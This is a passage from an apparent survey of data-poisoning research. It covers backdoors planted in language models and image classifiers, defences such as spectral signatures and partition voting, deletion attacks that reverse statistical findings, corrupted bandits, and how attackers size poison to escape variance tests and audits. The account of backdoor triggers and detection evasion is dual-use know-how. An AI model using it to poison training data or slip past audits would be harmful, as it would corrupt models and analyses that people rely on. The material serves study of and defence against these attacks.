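Here *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The penalty has the same effect as adding *a* examples with only the task and *c* examples with only the trigger, none of which show the trait. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. If *q* = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples give *L* = 3% on their own, 63% with 5,000 clean examples and 76% with 100,000 clean examples. Increasing the poison to 100,000 examples without clean ones leaves *L* at 3%, because the last term in the denominator is still 30.

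The formula also implies a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean examples, cutting the poisoned examples from 5,000 to 500 lowers L from 76% to 25%. In the experiment, the model began to learn the trait at about 500. The formula matches the experiment only qualitatively. With q = 1 and these constants, it predicts that the best mixture of 30,000 examples would be half poison, but the experiment peaked at 30%. It also can't explain why a second model, Gemma, learned the trait from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

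The effect seen with hidden signals in number lists also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues poisoned it with 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a patch in one corner and the wrong label. When they put the patch on digits they had never poisoned, the classifier gave 9.8% of them the attacker's label. This rate rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, but fell to 6.2% when they added 9,000 clean images of other digits instead.

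The clean data therefore have to resemble the poison. The German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists. The attack also weakened when the poison was so diluted that training batches averaged less than one poisoned example. A learner who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could conclude that it is harmless, then create a backdoor by mixing it with clean data of the same kind.

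Other studies have found that clean data weaken an attack. Clarke and colleagues cite one in which poisoning less than about 5% of the human preference data, which are used to train a model towards answers people like, failed to produce a general-purpose backdoor. In another study, on traits passed between models, replacing a quarter of the poisoned data with clean data almost stopped the transfer. Some backdoors therefore need a roughly constant number of poisoned points over the ranges tested, but this doesn't hold for poisoning in general.

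### Why general degradation scales differently

An attacker who wants to make a model worse on every kind of input usually needs to poison a certain fraction of the training data. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* sets the attacker's budget as a fraction, and its attack generates tens of thousands of poisoned images at once. It also finds that flipping labels alone does little harm to neural networks. Its results seem to suggest that the same fraction does less damage in a larger dataset. If so, the number of poisoned records needed to do the same damage must grow faster than the dataset.

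A change to the factory example shows why the two kinds of attack might differ. Suppose the readings come from many machines, and the learner estimates an average for each machine and for the whole factory. The attacker adds 20 readings of 3, all marked with a machine number that never occurs in the clean data. The factory's average rises by only 0.006, less than its chance variation, but the estimate for that machine is 3. With ten million clean readings, the factory's average would barely change, but the estimate for that machine would still be 3.

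The unused machine number corresponds to the trigger. Clean data contain no examples with the trigger, so they do little to counter what a model learns about it from the poison. But an attacker who wants to raise the factory's average has to shift a figure that includes every clean reading. Raising it by 0.1 with added readings of 3 takes about 345 of them if there are 10,000 clean readings, and about 345,000 if there are ten million.

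This also suggests why a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned points. To avoid relying on a single reading from a new machine, a learner might calculate each machine's average as if it already had 20 readings of 0. In that case, 20 poisoned readings of 3 give an estimate of 1.5, and 180 give 2.7. The number the attacker needs depends on the strength of this correction, not on how many readings the other machines supply. If the learner used a stronger correction for larger data sets, the attacker would need more poisoned readings for them.

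A neural network processes triggered and ordinary inputs with the same parameters, so further training on clean data can erode a backdoor even if the trigger never appears in that data. In one of the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. When the poison is spread throughout the training data, the model keeps training on new poisoned examples, which may partly explain why the amount of clean data matters so little in that case.

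### How corrupted records stand out as a group

A backdoor's poisoned examples have something in common, which can make them detectable as a group even if each looks normal. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for such a group inside the trained model. The learner trains a model on all the data, including any poison. An inner layer of the model turns each example into a list of numbers, called its representation. For each label, the learner finds the direction in which the representations vary most and removes the examples furthest from the average along it. The learner then trains a new model on the rest.

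This can work because a model with a backdoor must process the trigger differently from everything else, so the poisoned examples tend to form a cluster. Suppose they make up a fraction ε of the class, and their average lies a distance Δ from the clean average. Having two clusters adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between them, the same formula as when the attacker raised some of the factory's readings. But clean examples vary too. In photographs of dogs, for instance, the largest variation might come from the lighting. If σ² is the largest variance of the clean representations in any direction, the cluster will be prominent when roughly

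ε(1 − ε)Δ² > σ².

At ε = 10%, the left side is 0.09Δ², so the clusters must be about 3.3σ apart. At 1%, it is 0.0099Δ², and the distance rises to about 10σ. For small fractions, the guarantee that Tran, Li and Madry prove has the same form and requires the squared distance to be at least a constant times σ²/ε. The constant scales the distance by the same factor at every fraction, so a group ten times rarer must still be about three times as far away.

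This is bad for the learner if backdoors need a roughly constant number of examples. With 250 poisoned examples in a class of 2,500, the clusters must be 3.3σ apart. The required distance rises to 10σ in a class of 25,000 and 100σ in a class of 2.5 million. A random audit also becomes less likely to include any of the 250 as the class grows. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, the poison made up 0.00016% of the text. If we use that as ε and treat the whole text as one class, the required distance is about 790σ.

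The relevant fraction is the poisoned share of the class, which can be much larger than the poisoned share of the whole data set. If there are ten equal classes and the attacker gives all the poison the same label, poison that makes up 1% of the data set can make up about 10% of that class. Pretraining text has no labels that divide it into classes.

Later research has exposed two weaknesses in the method. First, it misses groups that have too little effect on the variance. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by estimating how the clean examples vary and rescaling the representations so that directions with a lot of ordinary variation count for less. Second, the method assumes that poisoned examples form a separate cluster. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents attacks that make the poisoned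 and clean representations overlap.

The learner also needs the training data, which somebody who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have. For that case, Pallakonda and colleagues compared a model's parameters with those of the original model it was fine-tuned from. By their measure, poisoned models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as models fine-tuned only on clean data. This comparison requires training a clean model in the same way as the suspect one, and they haven't tested how closely the two procedures must match. The models' representations were less informative. On ordinary requests, those of the smaller poisoned model had moved only 4% further than its clean counterpart's.

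### Guarantees against a limited number of changes

A learner who can't find the poisoned records may still be able to prove that a small number of them couldn't have changed a prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) does this by dividing the data and taking a vote.

Suppose the learner divides the training records into nine groups, using a fixed rule based on each record's own contents, and trains a separate model on each group alone. The nine models then vote on how to classify a new picture. Seven choose "cat" and two choose "dog".

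Adding or deleting one training record affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from "cat" to "dog", and the result goes from 7–2 to 6–3. A second change could make it 5–4, and a third 4–5. In general, the answer stays the same if there are fewer changes than half the gap between the two leading classes. Here the gap is 5, so the guarantee covers two changes. It includes deletions, which can matter as much as forgeries because removing a few observations is sometimes enough to reverse a statistical conclusion.

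The learner can calculate this from data that may already contain poison. If the training set differs from the clean data by at most two additions or deletions, the same procedure would have given the same answer on the clean data. That answer could still be wrong, because the models may have mistaken a dog for a cat. Replacing one record can use up both changes, since the new record may belong to a different group from the old one.

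Guarding against more changes requires more models. To withstand 250 changes, the gap must be at least 501 votes, so the learner needs at least 501 models even if they all agree. Each model then learns from about 0.2% of the data, which may be enough for an easy task but not for a hard one. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of their test images against more than 500 added images when classifying handwritten digits, but against only nine when classifying small colour photographs. Collecting more data helps if the number of models stays the same, because each model gets more to learn from while one corrupted record can still change only one vote.

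The exact method of Sosnin and colleagues describes an ordinary training run, with no change to how the model trains, as one large system of equations and inequalities. The system covers the corrupted data, each prediction and update during training, and the final test. Earlier methods calculated, after every update, a range that was sure to contain each parameter. These ranges also include values that no real attack could produce, and the excess builds up as training continues, so the final range may be too wide to guarantee anything. The exact method avoids this by treating the whole run as one problem.

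This precision takes a lot of computation. The parameters are known numbers when an attack targets a finished model, but here they depend on the corrupted data, so the equations multiply unknown parameters by other unknown quantities. Every training step adds more of these products. Sosnin and colleagues describe the framework as a proof of concept and suggest using it to study what the best attacks look like and where faster methods are too pessimistic.

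The guarantee also holds only for one set of starting parameters and one order of the data, and every altered record must keep its original place. It therefore covers modified and substituted records but not added ones, which would change the order. A learner who trains with the certified settings is protected, but can't assume that another random seed would be equally safe. In the SilentCall runs, changing only the seed moved the attack's success rate from 23% to 99.7%.

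## Limits on the total change: steering a statistical conclusion

Deep Partition Aggregation limits the effect of a few bad records by taking a vote among many models. A statistical analysis usually fits one model to all the data and reports a single estimate, so it lacks this protection. Deleting some true observations and repeating others can be enough to reverse the conclusion.

### Whole-number weights

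A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, the probability distribution for an unknown quantity before the data arrive. The likelihood of an observation measures how probable it is under each possible value of the unknown. Multiplying the prior by the likelihoods of all the observations, then rescaling, gives the posterior. When an attacker deletes and copies observations using the whole-number weights w of Carreau and colleagues, the posterior becomes proportional to

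prior × likelihood₁^w₁ × likelihood₂^w₂ × … × likelihoodₙ^wₙ.

A weight of 0 turns an observation's likelihood into 1, so the observation has no effect, and a weight of 3 counts it three times.

B caps the total amount by which the weights differ from 1, counting both deletions and extra copies, and L caps each individual weight. If ten observations have weights (1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1), the differences from 1 add up to 4 and the largest weight is 3, so B must be at least 4 and L at least 3.

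B also limits the number of records changed, because the weights are whole numbers. Each changed weight moves by at least 1, so the number of changed records can't exceed the total change (here, 3 records and a total of 4). If L is 2, the two are equal, since the attacker can only delete or double a record. If L is 1, the attacker can only delete records. For the factory's corruption vector, the total didn't limit the number of changes, because a total of 100 could be 10,000 changes of 0.01.

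The attacker also chooses a target posterior and looks for the permitted weights that bring the learner's posterior closest to it in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Deleting an observation helps if it fits the learner's current beliefs better than it fits the target, and copying it helps in the opposite case. Finding the best whole-number weights is hard, so Carreau and colleagues either change one weight at a time or allow fractional weights, which makes the problem convex, and then round the answer. Rounding can undo some of the benefit. In their simulation, some of the rounded attacks ended up further from the target when B rose above 40.

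### From simulated data to a microcredit trial

That simulation has 100 points scattered around a line with a slope of 0.3. The attacker wants the learner to believe that the slope is about zero, with every other conclusion unchanged, and may at most double a point. The posterior overlaps substantially with the target at B = 20, and their means almost coincide at B = 30.

Carreau and colleagues then attacked a model of house prices in Boston, fitted to 404 records with 13 characteristics each. Changing 30 records, about 7%, cut the coefficient for the number of rooms from 3.2 to 0.8. The attack removed expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few, and duplicated an outlier that had many rooms but a middling price. The coefficient for a house's age hardly changed.

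A more informative prior helped the learner a little. When the prior was centred on 3.0 with a variance of 0.1, an attack with the same budget lowered the coefficient to 0.67, compared with 0.61 under a vague prior. With a variance of 0.01, the coefficient fell only to 1.38. But 3.0 is close to the clean estimate, so this prior worked as a trusted reference. A prior with the same variance but centred on the wrong value would have biased the estimate even without an attack.

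The most striking case is a randomised trial of microcredit (small loans) in Mexico, with 16,560 observations of business profit. On the clean data, the estimated effect of access to loans is −4.71, with a posterior standard deviation of 6.02. Zero is less than one standard deviation away, so the trial didn't show that the loans raised or lowered profit. After 20 deletions and copies (0.12% of the data), the estimate became 6.28, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker who checks only whether the interval includes zero would now expand the programme.

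The attack also cut the posterior standard deviation to 3.22. The number of observations had barely changed, so the estimated variance of profits, most of which had come from a handful of extreme observations, must have fallen by about 70%.

### How few deletions reverse a finding

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) had already examined this trial, without considering an attacker, to find how many observations an analyst would have to drop to change a published conclusion. An ordinary regression estimates the effect at −4.55 dollars of profit per fortnight, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88. Dropping one household out of about 16,500 changes the estimate to 0.4. Dropping 15 changes it to 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant result in the opposite direction.

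The one household moved the difference between the two group averages by 4.95. If about half of the households were offered loans, its profit over two weeks must have been about $41,000 below its group's average. A learner who discarded extreme profits as a precaution would also delete this household, which could reverse the sign of the estimate without any attacker.

Carreau and colleagues found that an attack limited to one deletion doesn't always remove the extreme household. With a moderate target, the attack deleted a different observation and moved the estimate only to −3.67. Deleting the extreme household would have moved the estimate further, but it would also have changed the estimated noise in the data, which the target posterior specified too. The attack deleted that household only when the target effect was much larger.

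Testing every possible set of deletions is impractical, since there are more than a billion ways to drop 4 observations from 400, and at one second per analysis they would take over 33 years to check. Broderick and colleagues instead calculate how fast the estimate changes as each observation's weight falls, rank the observations by this influence, and drop them in order until the approximation predicts a reversal. Repeating the analysis once without those observations shows whether the conclusion changes, although a smaller set might also work. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to gene data, notes that the approximation is most accurate for small sets. A result that could be reversed only by dropping a large set isn't fragile in the sense that matters here.

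The results varied widely. In a study of Medicaid in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data reversed the sign of some estimated health effects. Other findings survived the removal of 5% or even 10%. Broderick and colleagues recommend more caution when applying fragile results to somewhat different populations, but they don't suggest discarding them. The learner can use a result's fragility to see how small a successful attack could be, though fragility isn't evidence of poisoning.

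### Why noisy data are easier to steer

An attacker who can only delete and copy records can use only the values already in the data. Deleting a reading from the factory's batch moves the average by roughly that reading's distance from the average, divided by n, so the choice of reading wouldn't matter if all the readings were nearly equal. In a regression on one input, a record's influence is proportional to its residual times its input's distance from the centre, so the records most useful to the attacker lie near the ends of the line and far above or below it.

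Carreau and colleagues tested this by varying the noise in their simulated data while allowing ten changes. With very little noise, the slope hardly moved from 0.3. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the slope fell to about 0.05. They attribute this to outliers, but the simulated noise was normally distributed, so these were the points that fell furthest from the line by chance. Broderick and colleagues find that a result can be fragile without gross outliers, even when the model is exactly right. Fragility depends mostly on how far the estimate must move to change the conclusion, relative to the noise.

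Suppose the factory's average is 0.05, and the attacker wants to bring it down to zero by deleting the highest readings. The normal distribution gives the share they must delete:

| Standard deviation of the readings | Number of readings | Average, in standard errors | Share to delete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 10 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 2.0% |
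| 2 | 1,000,000 | 25 | 0.9% |

Doubling the spread of the readings more than halves the share the attacker must delete. Collecting a hundred times as many readings doesn't change that share, even though it makes the standard error ten times smaller. Chance deviations cancel out as the data grow, but the attacker picks deviations that all point the same way. An average that looks overwhelming, at 25 standard errors above zero, can therefore be eliminated by deleting 1% of the readings. More data still help the learner by increasing the number of readings the attacker must delete, since 2% is 200 readings in the smaller batch and 20,000 in the larger one.

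Broderick and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the effect of deletions that holds for data of any shape. To the accuracy of their approximation, deleting k records moves an estimate by at most about √k standard errors. Reversing the sign of an estimate 10 standard errors from zero therefore takes at least about 100 deletions, and usually many more. The extreme household in Mexico moved the estimate by 0.84 standard errors, close to the limit of about one for a single record.

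### Aiming at a decision

Most attackers don't care about every detail of a target posterior. Naveiro and colleagues therefore replace the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a measure that can be limited to chosen summaries, such as the mean of one coefficient.

An attack that targets only one coefficient can move it further, but it can also disturb the others. In a simulation with 200 observations and two correlated inputs, the attacker tried to move the first coefficient from about 2 to 0, using up to 100 changes. An attack aimed only at that coefficient succeeded, but it also pushed the other coefficient from −0.8 to about 0.7. An attack that tried to preserve the rest of the posterior moved the first coefficient only to 0.5, while the other stayed near −0.6. A learner who knows what sign the second coefficient should have might notice the first attack.

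The same method can target a decision directly. Naveiro and colleagues used a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 homes across Minnesota. A regulator has to decide whether to order work to reduce the radon level in a new home in Lake County. The work costs 2,000, and on the clean data the expected health cost of doing nothing is 2,188, so the regulator should order it. A developer who wants to avoid this can delete homes from the survey, but none in Lake County. Deleting seven homes lowered the expected health cost to 1,976, which made doing nothing the better choice.

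Homes elsewhere matter because the model is hierarchical, meaning it estimates each county's level partly from its own homes and partly from a pattern shared by all counties. Deleting the seven homes lowered both the predicted level for Lake County and the estimated variation between homes. Lower variation reduces the expected cost even if the typical home's level stays the same, because the model works with the logarithm of radon and a few very high levels account for much of the cost.

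The attack needed to move the expected cost by only about 9%. Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the decision there was close, so seven deletions isn't typical. As with the factory's rule for stopping production, the margin of the decision determines how much corruption the learner can tolerate.

This work also shows a limit of ranking observations only once. When an attack only deletes records and targets one summary, its one-step version gives essentially the same ranking as the influence method of Broderick and colleagues. Naveiro and colleagues compared this version with attacks that update the ranking as they go, trying to hide a link between frequent flooding and zinc pollution in 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. One updated attack deleted 20 samples and reduced the estimated effect from 0.42 to 0.05, with an interval that included zero. The one-step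 attack didn't reach zero even with 40 deletions. A learner who checks fragility with a single ranking could therefore overestimate how safe a result is, at least when the deletions make up a sizeable share of the data.

An attacker may also want to change how certain the learner is. In the simulation with 100 points, Carreau and colleagues doubled the posterior standard deviation of the slope with 25 changes. Making the learner more confident was harder, since 35 or more changes reduced the standard deviation by only about a quarter. Extra uncertainty would suit an attacker who wants to keep a regulator from reaching a conclusion.

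### Removing duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find, so the learner could remove them all. Carreau and colleagues reply that real data sets often contain genuine duplicates, which the learner would lose too. They add that the attack still works with deletions alone, which they consider far harder to detect. The evidence supports the claim that deletions alone can work, since 15 were enough in the microcredit trial and seven in the radon survey.

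The deletions are easier to detect if the learner also has a list of participants, which would show that some are missing. But trials also lose participants for innocent reasons. Broderick and colleagues point out that surveyors fail to find people, some people refuse to answer, and some answers get lost in processing. Fifteen missing households out of 16,560 would hardly stand out. An auditor could recognize the attack from which households are missing, but one who drew 100 names at random from the list would have only about a 9% chance of picking any of the 15.

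### Learners who keep collecting data

An analyst with one fixed data set can't gather more data after the attacker's budget runs out, but some learners can. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, the learner has K options with unknown average rewards between 0 and 1. In each of T rounds it picks one and sees only that option's reward. An advertising platform faces this problem when it decides which advert to show. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses compared with always picking the best option.

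*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) adds an attacker who may alter the rewards, as when a bot searches but never clicks on a competitor's advert. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any option's reward, whether or not the learner picks that option, and C is the total over all rounds. C limits the sum of the changes, whereas the cap on the Q-learning agent's rewards limited only each step. The corruption in a round is at most 1, so a total of 100 requires at least 100 corrupted rounds and could be spread over far more. With Carreau and colleagues' weights, the total was instead an upper limit on the number of corrupted records.

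Even a small C can make standard methods fail badly. One such method tries each option in turn and permanently drops any whose average is clearly worse than another's. When the options differ a lot, it needs only a few tries to drop one. An attacker who corrupts those early rounds can get the best option dropped, and the learner then loses reward in every later round.

Corruption totalling C can move an average of n rewards by at most C/n, the same limit as B/n in the factory. If the learner knew C, it could widen its margin of error by that much before dropping anything. When C is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the method side by side, some of which the learner uses only rarely. If C is 100 and a copy handles a random 1% of the rounds, it receives only about 1 unit of corruption on average. The rarely used copies learn slowly but are less affected by corruption, and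 their conclusions can override those of the faster copies.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, found a simpler method with a much better guarantee. It works in longer and longer periods and estimates each option's value using only data from the previous period. It never drops an option for good, but tries the apparently bad ones only occasionally. Corruption in one period therefore has a limited effect on later ones.

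Suppose there are K = 10 options, the best beats each of the others by 0.1, and the learner plays a million rounds. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the guaranteed regret without corruption is about 1,240. With C = 100, the bound from Gupta and colleagues adds K × C, or 1,000, for a total of about 2,240. The bound from Lykouris and colleagues instead adds K × C divided by the 0.1 gap for each of the nine worse options, for a total of about 91,000. Picking a wrong option every time would give a regret of 100,000. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that a learner with near-optimal regret on clean rewards can't do better than a linear dependence on C.

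### What a bound guarantees when C is unknown

Neither method needs to know C in advance. The bound holds for whatever total the attacker used, so it guarantees that the learner lost little reward if there was little corruption. The learner can't use the bound to detect corruption, measure it, or find out how much reward it lost.

The guarantee is useful if C grows much more slowly than the number of rounds, T, because the loss per round then shrinks towards zero. An attacker who can fully corrupt 1% of the rounds indefinitely has a C of 0.01 × T. With 10 options, K × C is then 0.1 × T, or 0.1 per round, which is what the learner in the example would lose by always choosing the wrong option.

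The extra regret also depends on whether the attacker sees the learner's choice before changing the reward. Lykouris and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't, as do Gupta and colleagues. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows that seeing the choice makes the extra regret K times as large, even for a learner who knows C. An attacker who can't see the choice wastes many of its changes to an option's reward on rounds when the learner picks a different option.

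When C is unknown, an attacker who sees the learner's choices can defeat this kind of guarantee. Suppose option A gives an average reward of 0.5, and the learner's regret without corruption is at most 1,000 over a million rounds. If option B always gives 0, the learner can pick it at most 2,000 times. Now suppose B really gives 1, but the attacker changes the reward to 0 whenever the learner picks B. The learner receives the same rewards as if B always gave 0, so it still picks B at most 2,000 times. The attacker has changed rewards by at most 2,000 in total, and the learner has lost about 499,000. An attacker who couldn't see the choices would have had to change B's reward in all million rounds.

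*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) credits Bogunovic and colleagues with the general result that, against such an attacker, no learner can guarantee regret of about √T plus a multiple of C for every C at once. A learner could instead assume that C is at most √T. Regret then stays proportional to √T if the assumption holds, but the learner has no useful guarantee if C exceeds that limit. Over a million rounds, the limit is 1,000.

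The learner can also choose a different upper limit for C. According to *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026), any limit that is at least C gives a valid guarantee, but setting it too high can make the guaranteed regret larger. The learner needs an outside reason to believe the limit, such as knowing how many clicks or reviews an attacker could have produced.

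## Choosing a budget: damage against the chance of detection

If the budget reflects a limit on access, an attacker should use all of it, because extra corruption adds damage and has no downside within the limit. But the risk of detection usually rises gradually, so an attacker who worries about it has no obvious stopping point and must weigh each increase in damage against the added risk.

The simplest way to do this is to maximise

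expected damage = damage if undetected × probability of escaping detection.

The formula assumes that detection reduces the damage to zero. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) argue for this assumption in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* on the grounds that poisoned records have no effect once the learner has found and removed them. The assumption doesn't hold for an attacker who gains when the learner throws the data out.

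Suppose the attacker raises every factory reading by the same amount, and the learner knows the clean mean and tests the average with a 5% false alarm rate:

| Shift in the average | Chance of escaping | Expected shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 87% | 0.0044 |
| 0.01 | 74% | 0.0074 |
| 0.0145 | 58% | 0.0084 |
| 0.02 | 36% | 0.0072 |
| 0.03 | 9% | 0.0026 |

The best shift is about 0.0145, even though the learner detects it 42% of the time. At that point, making the shift 1% larger would make escaping detection 1% less likely. An attacker who maximised damage under a cap of 0.03 per reading would shift by the full 0.03 and expect to do much less damage. One who accepted at most a 10% chance of detection would stop at 0.0036.

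The best shift also depends on what the attacker counts as damage. If damage grows with the square of the error, the best shift rises to about 0.02. If the attacker only wants to reverse a decision, the best shift is the smallest one that crosses the decision threshold, since a larger shift raises the chance of detection without doing more damage.

### The variance left by a hidden shift

A learner estimating this year's average has no known value to check it against. But last year's records may show that the readings have a variance of 1, and the learner may have good reason to think this hasn't changed. As before, if an attacker picks a fraction e of the readings without regard to their values and raises each by D, the average shifts by eD and the variance increases by about e(1 − e)D².

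If the learner tolerates a rise in variance of up to V, the attacker must keep D at or below √(V / (e(1 − e))) to avoid detection, which limits the shift in the average to √(Ve / (1 − e)). When e is small, this limit is about √(Ve), so the attacker must corrupt four times as many readings to double the largest undetected shift.

In the factory, a variance test with a 5% false alarm rate allows the variance to rise by about 0.023. Within that limit, an attacker can shift the mean by 0.011 by corrupting 0.5% of the readings, by 0.022 by corrupting 2%, or by 0.045 by corrupting 8%. The test would still detect each of these shifts about half the time, because chance variation can push the variance over the threshold.

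A similar limit holds for records with many parts and for attackers who choose their changes more cleverly. *Online Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) uses a lemma from Diakonikolas and Kane that bounds the error in the mean by a constant times

δ + √(ε × excess variance).

Here ε is the corrupted fraction, and the excess variance is how far the variance in the worst direction exceeds 1. The term δ reflects how far the mean of the clean records could move if somebody removed a fraction ε of them. δ remains even when there is no excess variance, for example when an attacker who can see the data imitates a uniform shift.

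### Adding an audit

The variance test pushes the attacker towards many small changes, and a random audit makes many changes risky. Suppose the learner picks 100 of the n readings at random and compares each with its source. If k readings are corrupt, the audit finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − k/n)^100.

(This treats each pick as independent, which makes almost no difference when the audit covers 1% of the readings.) The size of the changes doesn't matter as long as the comparison is accurate enough to reveal them. The audit succeeds 10% of the time with 10 corrupt readings out of 10,000, and 95% of the time with 300.

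The table shows how the two checks perform against an attacker who wants to raise the factory's average by 0.02 (a total change of 200) or by 0.005 (a total change of 50). The attacker again picks readings without looking at their values and changes each by the same amount. We assume the audit raises no false alarms, so the combined false alarm rate is still 5%.

| Shift | Readings changed | Size of each change | Variance test catches it | Audit catches it | At least one catches it |
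| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 50 | 4 | over 99.9% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 100 | 2 | 87% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 155 | 1.3 | 56% | 79% | 91% |
| 0.02 | 200 | 1 | 40% | 87% | 92% |
| 0.02 | 400 | 0.5 | 17% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.005 | 10 | 5 | 55% | 10% | 59% |
| 0.005 | 25 | 2 | 18% | 22% | 36% |
| 0.005 | 50 | 1 | 10% | 39% | 45% |
| 0.005 | 100 | 0.5 | 7% | 63% | 66% |

If the attacker shifts the average by 0.02, making 50 changes is obvious in the sum of squares, and making 400 is almost certain to be caught by the audit. The attacker's best choice is about 155 changes, which escape detection only 9% of the time. For a shift of 0.005, the attacker can escape detection 64% of the time with about 25 changes, but this shift is only half the average's ordinary chance variation.

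This attacker maximises the expected shift by aiming for a shift of a little under 0.009. The attack then escapes detection slightly more than 40% of the time, so the expected shift is about 0.004.

Both checks are needed to limit the damage. With only the variance test, the attacker could raise every reading by the same large amount without changing the variance. If the defender relied on the audit alone, the attacker could add 50,000 to a single reading and escape 99% of the time. The checks work well together because they measure unrelated things, so a change that helps the attacker pass one tends to make the other harder to pass. A second test for extreme values would have added much less protection.

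An attacker who sees the readings first can imitate a uniform shift of 0.02 exactly by altering about 80 suitable readings. The variance test then flags the data no more often than its 5% false alarm rate, and the audit finds a corrupt reading 55% of the time. This method could raise the expected shift to about 0.009, more than double its previous value. The learner would have to audit about 370 readings to find at least one of the 80 changes 95% of the time. An attacker who knew that the learner tested only the variance could succeed with even fewer changes.

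Collecting more data helps the learner against a shift of a given size. With a million readings, the variance test tolerates a rise of only 0.0023, so the blind attacker would have to corrupt about 15% of the readings to keep a shift of 0.02 within that tolerance. An audit of 100 readings would almost certainly find at least one corrupt reading. But the average is also ten times more precise, so the learner may care about a shift of 0.002. The attacker can hide a shift of that size by corrupting only about 1,700 readings, and the same audit would find at least one of them only 16% of the time.

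### Measuring attack strength against detectability

Frederickson and colleagues measured the trade-off for a linear model trained with Lasso, which gives most unhelpful features a weight of zero. They started with an existing attack that maximises damage within a region chosen by the attacker. This attack placed its poisoned records on the edge of the region, often far from any real data.

They mixed two of these records with 40 genuine ones from each of three data sets, covering spam, credit applications and votes in the US Congress. Three of the four outlier detectors they tried gave the poisoned records the highest scores in every case.

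They then changed the attacker's objective by subtracting a penalty that grew as a poisoned record became more of an outlier. In most cases, the new poisoned records no longer had the highest outlier scores. Across the three data sets, attacks with a larger effect on the model generally had higher scores.

Frederickson and colleagues also measured accuracy on small artificial data sets, each with 50 genuine records and one poisoned record. Without a check, the poisoned record lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. They then had the learner discard any record too far from its nearest neighbour. The best attack that could pass this check lowered accuracy to 94.1% with a distance limit of 1, 94.2% with a limit of 3 and 93.9% with a limit of 5. They recommend a strict limit in this case, but these results barely support that, since the loosest limit did almost as well as the strictest.

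An attacker who knows the limit can place the poison just inside it, but a record just outside does no damage, so uncertainty about the limit reduces the damage an attacker can expect to do. Suppose the damage equals the distance, and the attacker thinks limits of 1, 3 and 5 are equally likely. A record at distance 5 passes a third of the time, for an expected damage of 1.67. A record at distance 3 is a better choice because it passes two-thirds of the time, for an expected damage of 2. If the attacker knew that the limit was 5, the damage would be 5.

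### Backdoors that must survive repair

The attacker may also have to account for repairs to the trained model. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) studied backdoors in image classifiers where the learner holds a small set of trusted images. The learner can use these images to test whether the model contains a backdoor, or to repair the model as a precaution through further training meant to remove anything the images don't support.

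They argue that adding too many poisoned images (over-poisoning) makes the backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect, and that adding too few (under-poisoning) has the opposite effect.

They report detectability as the probability that their detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. This number doesn't specify a false alarm rate, so it can't be put directly into the formula for expected damage. The last column below is a rough conversion that assumes the scores of clean and poisoned models follow bell curves of equal width and the learner accepts a 5% false alarm rate.

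| Data set | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | Detectability | Success rate × chance of escaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 | 64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 | 67% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 | 3% |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 | 19% |

On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small pictures in 10 classes, going from 5 poisoned images to 20 makes the backdoor much more reliable, but the higher risk of detection cancels nearly all of the gain. Once the attack succeeds almost every time, adding more poisoned images makes little difference to detectability.

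Attacks that left the labels correct were less efficient. On CIFAR-10, one such attack needed 750 images to reach a 60% success rate, and its detectability was 0.81. An attacker might choose this kind of attack to get past someone inspecting the images, but it made the trained model easier to recognise as poisoned.

Lukas and Kerschbaum conclude that attacks on larger models and data sets are easier to detect, but the ImageNet result may partly reflect how the attack was set up. An ImageNet class has only about 1,000 images, so 4,000 poisoned images with the same label would outnumber the genuine ones by roughly four to one. A learner who had the training data could notice this by counting the images in each class.

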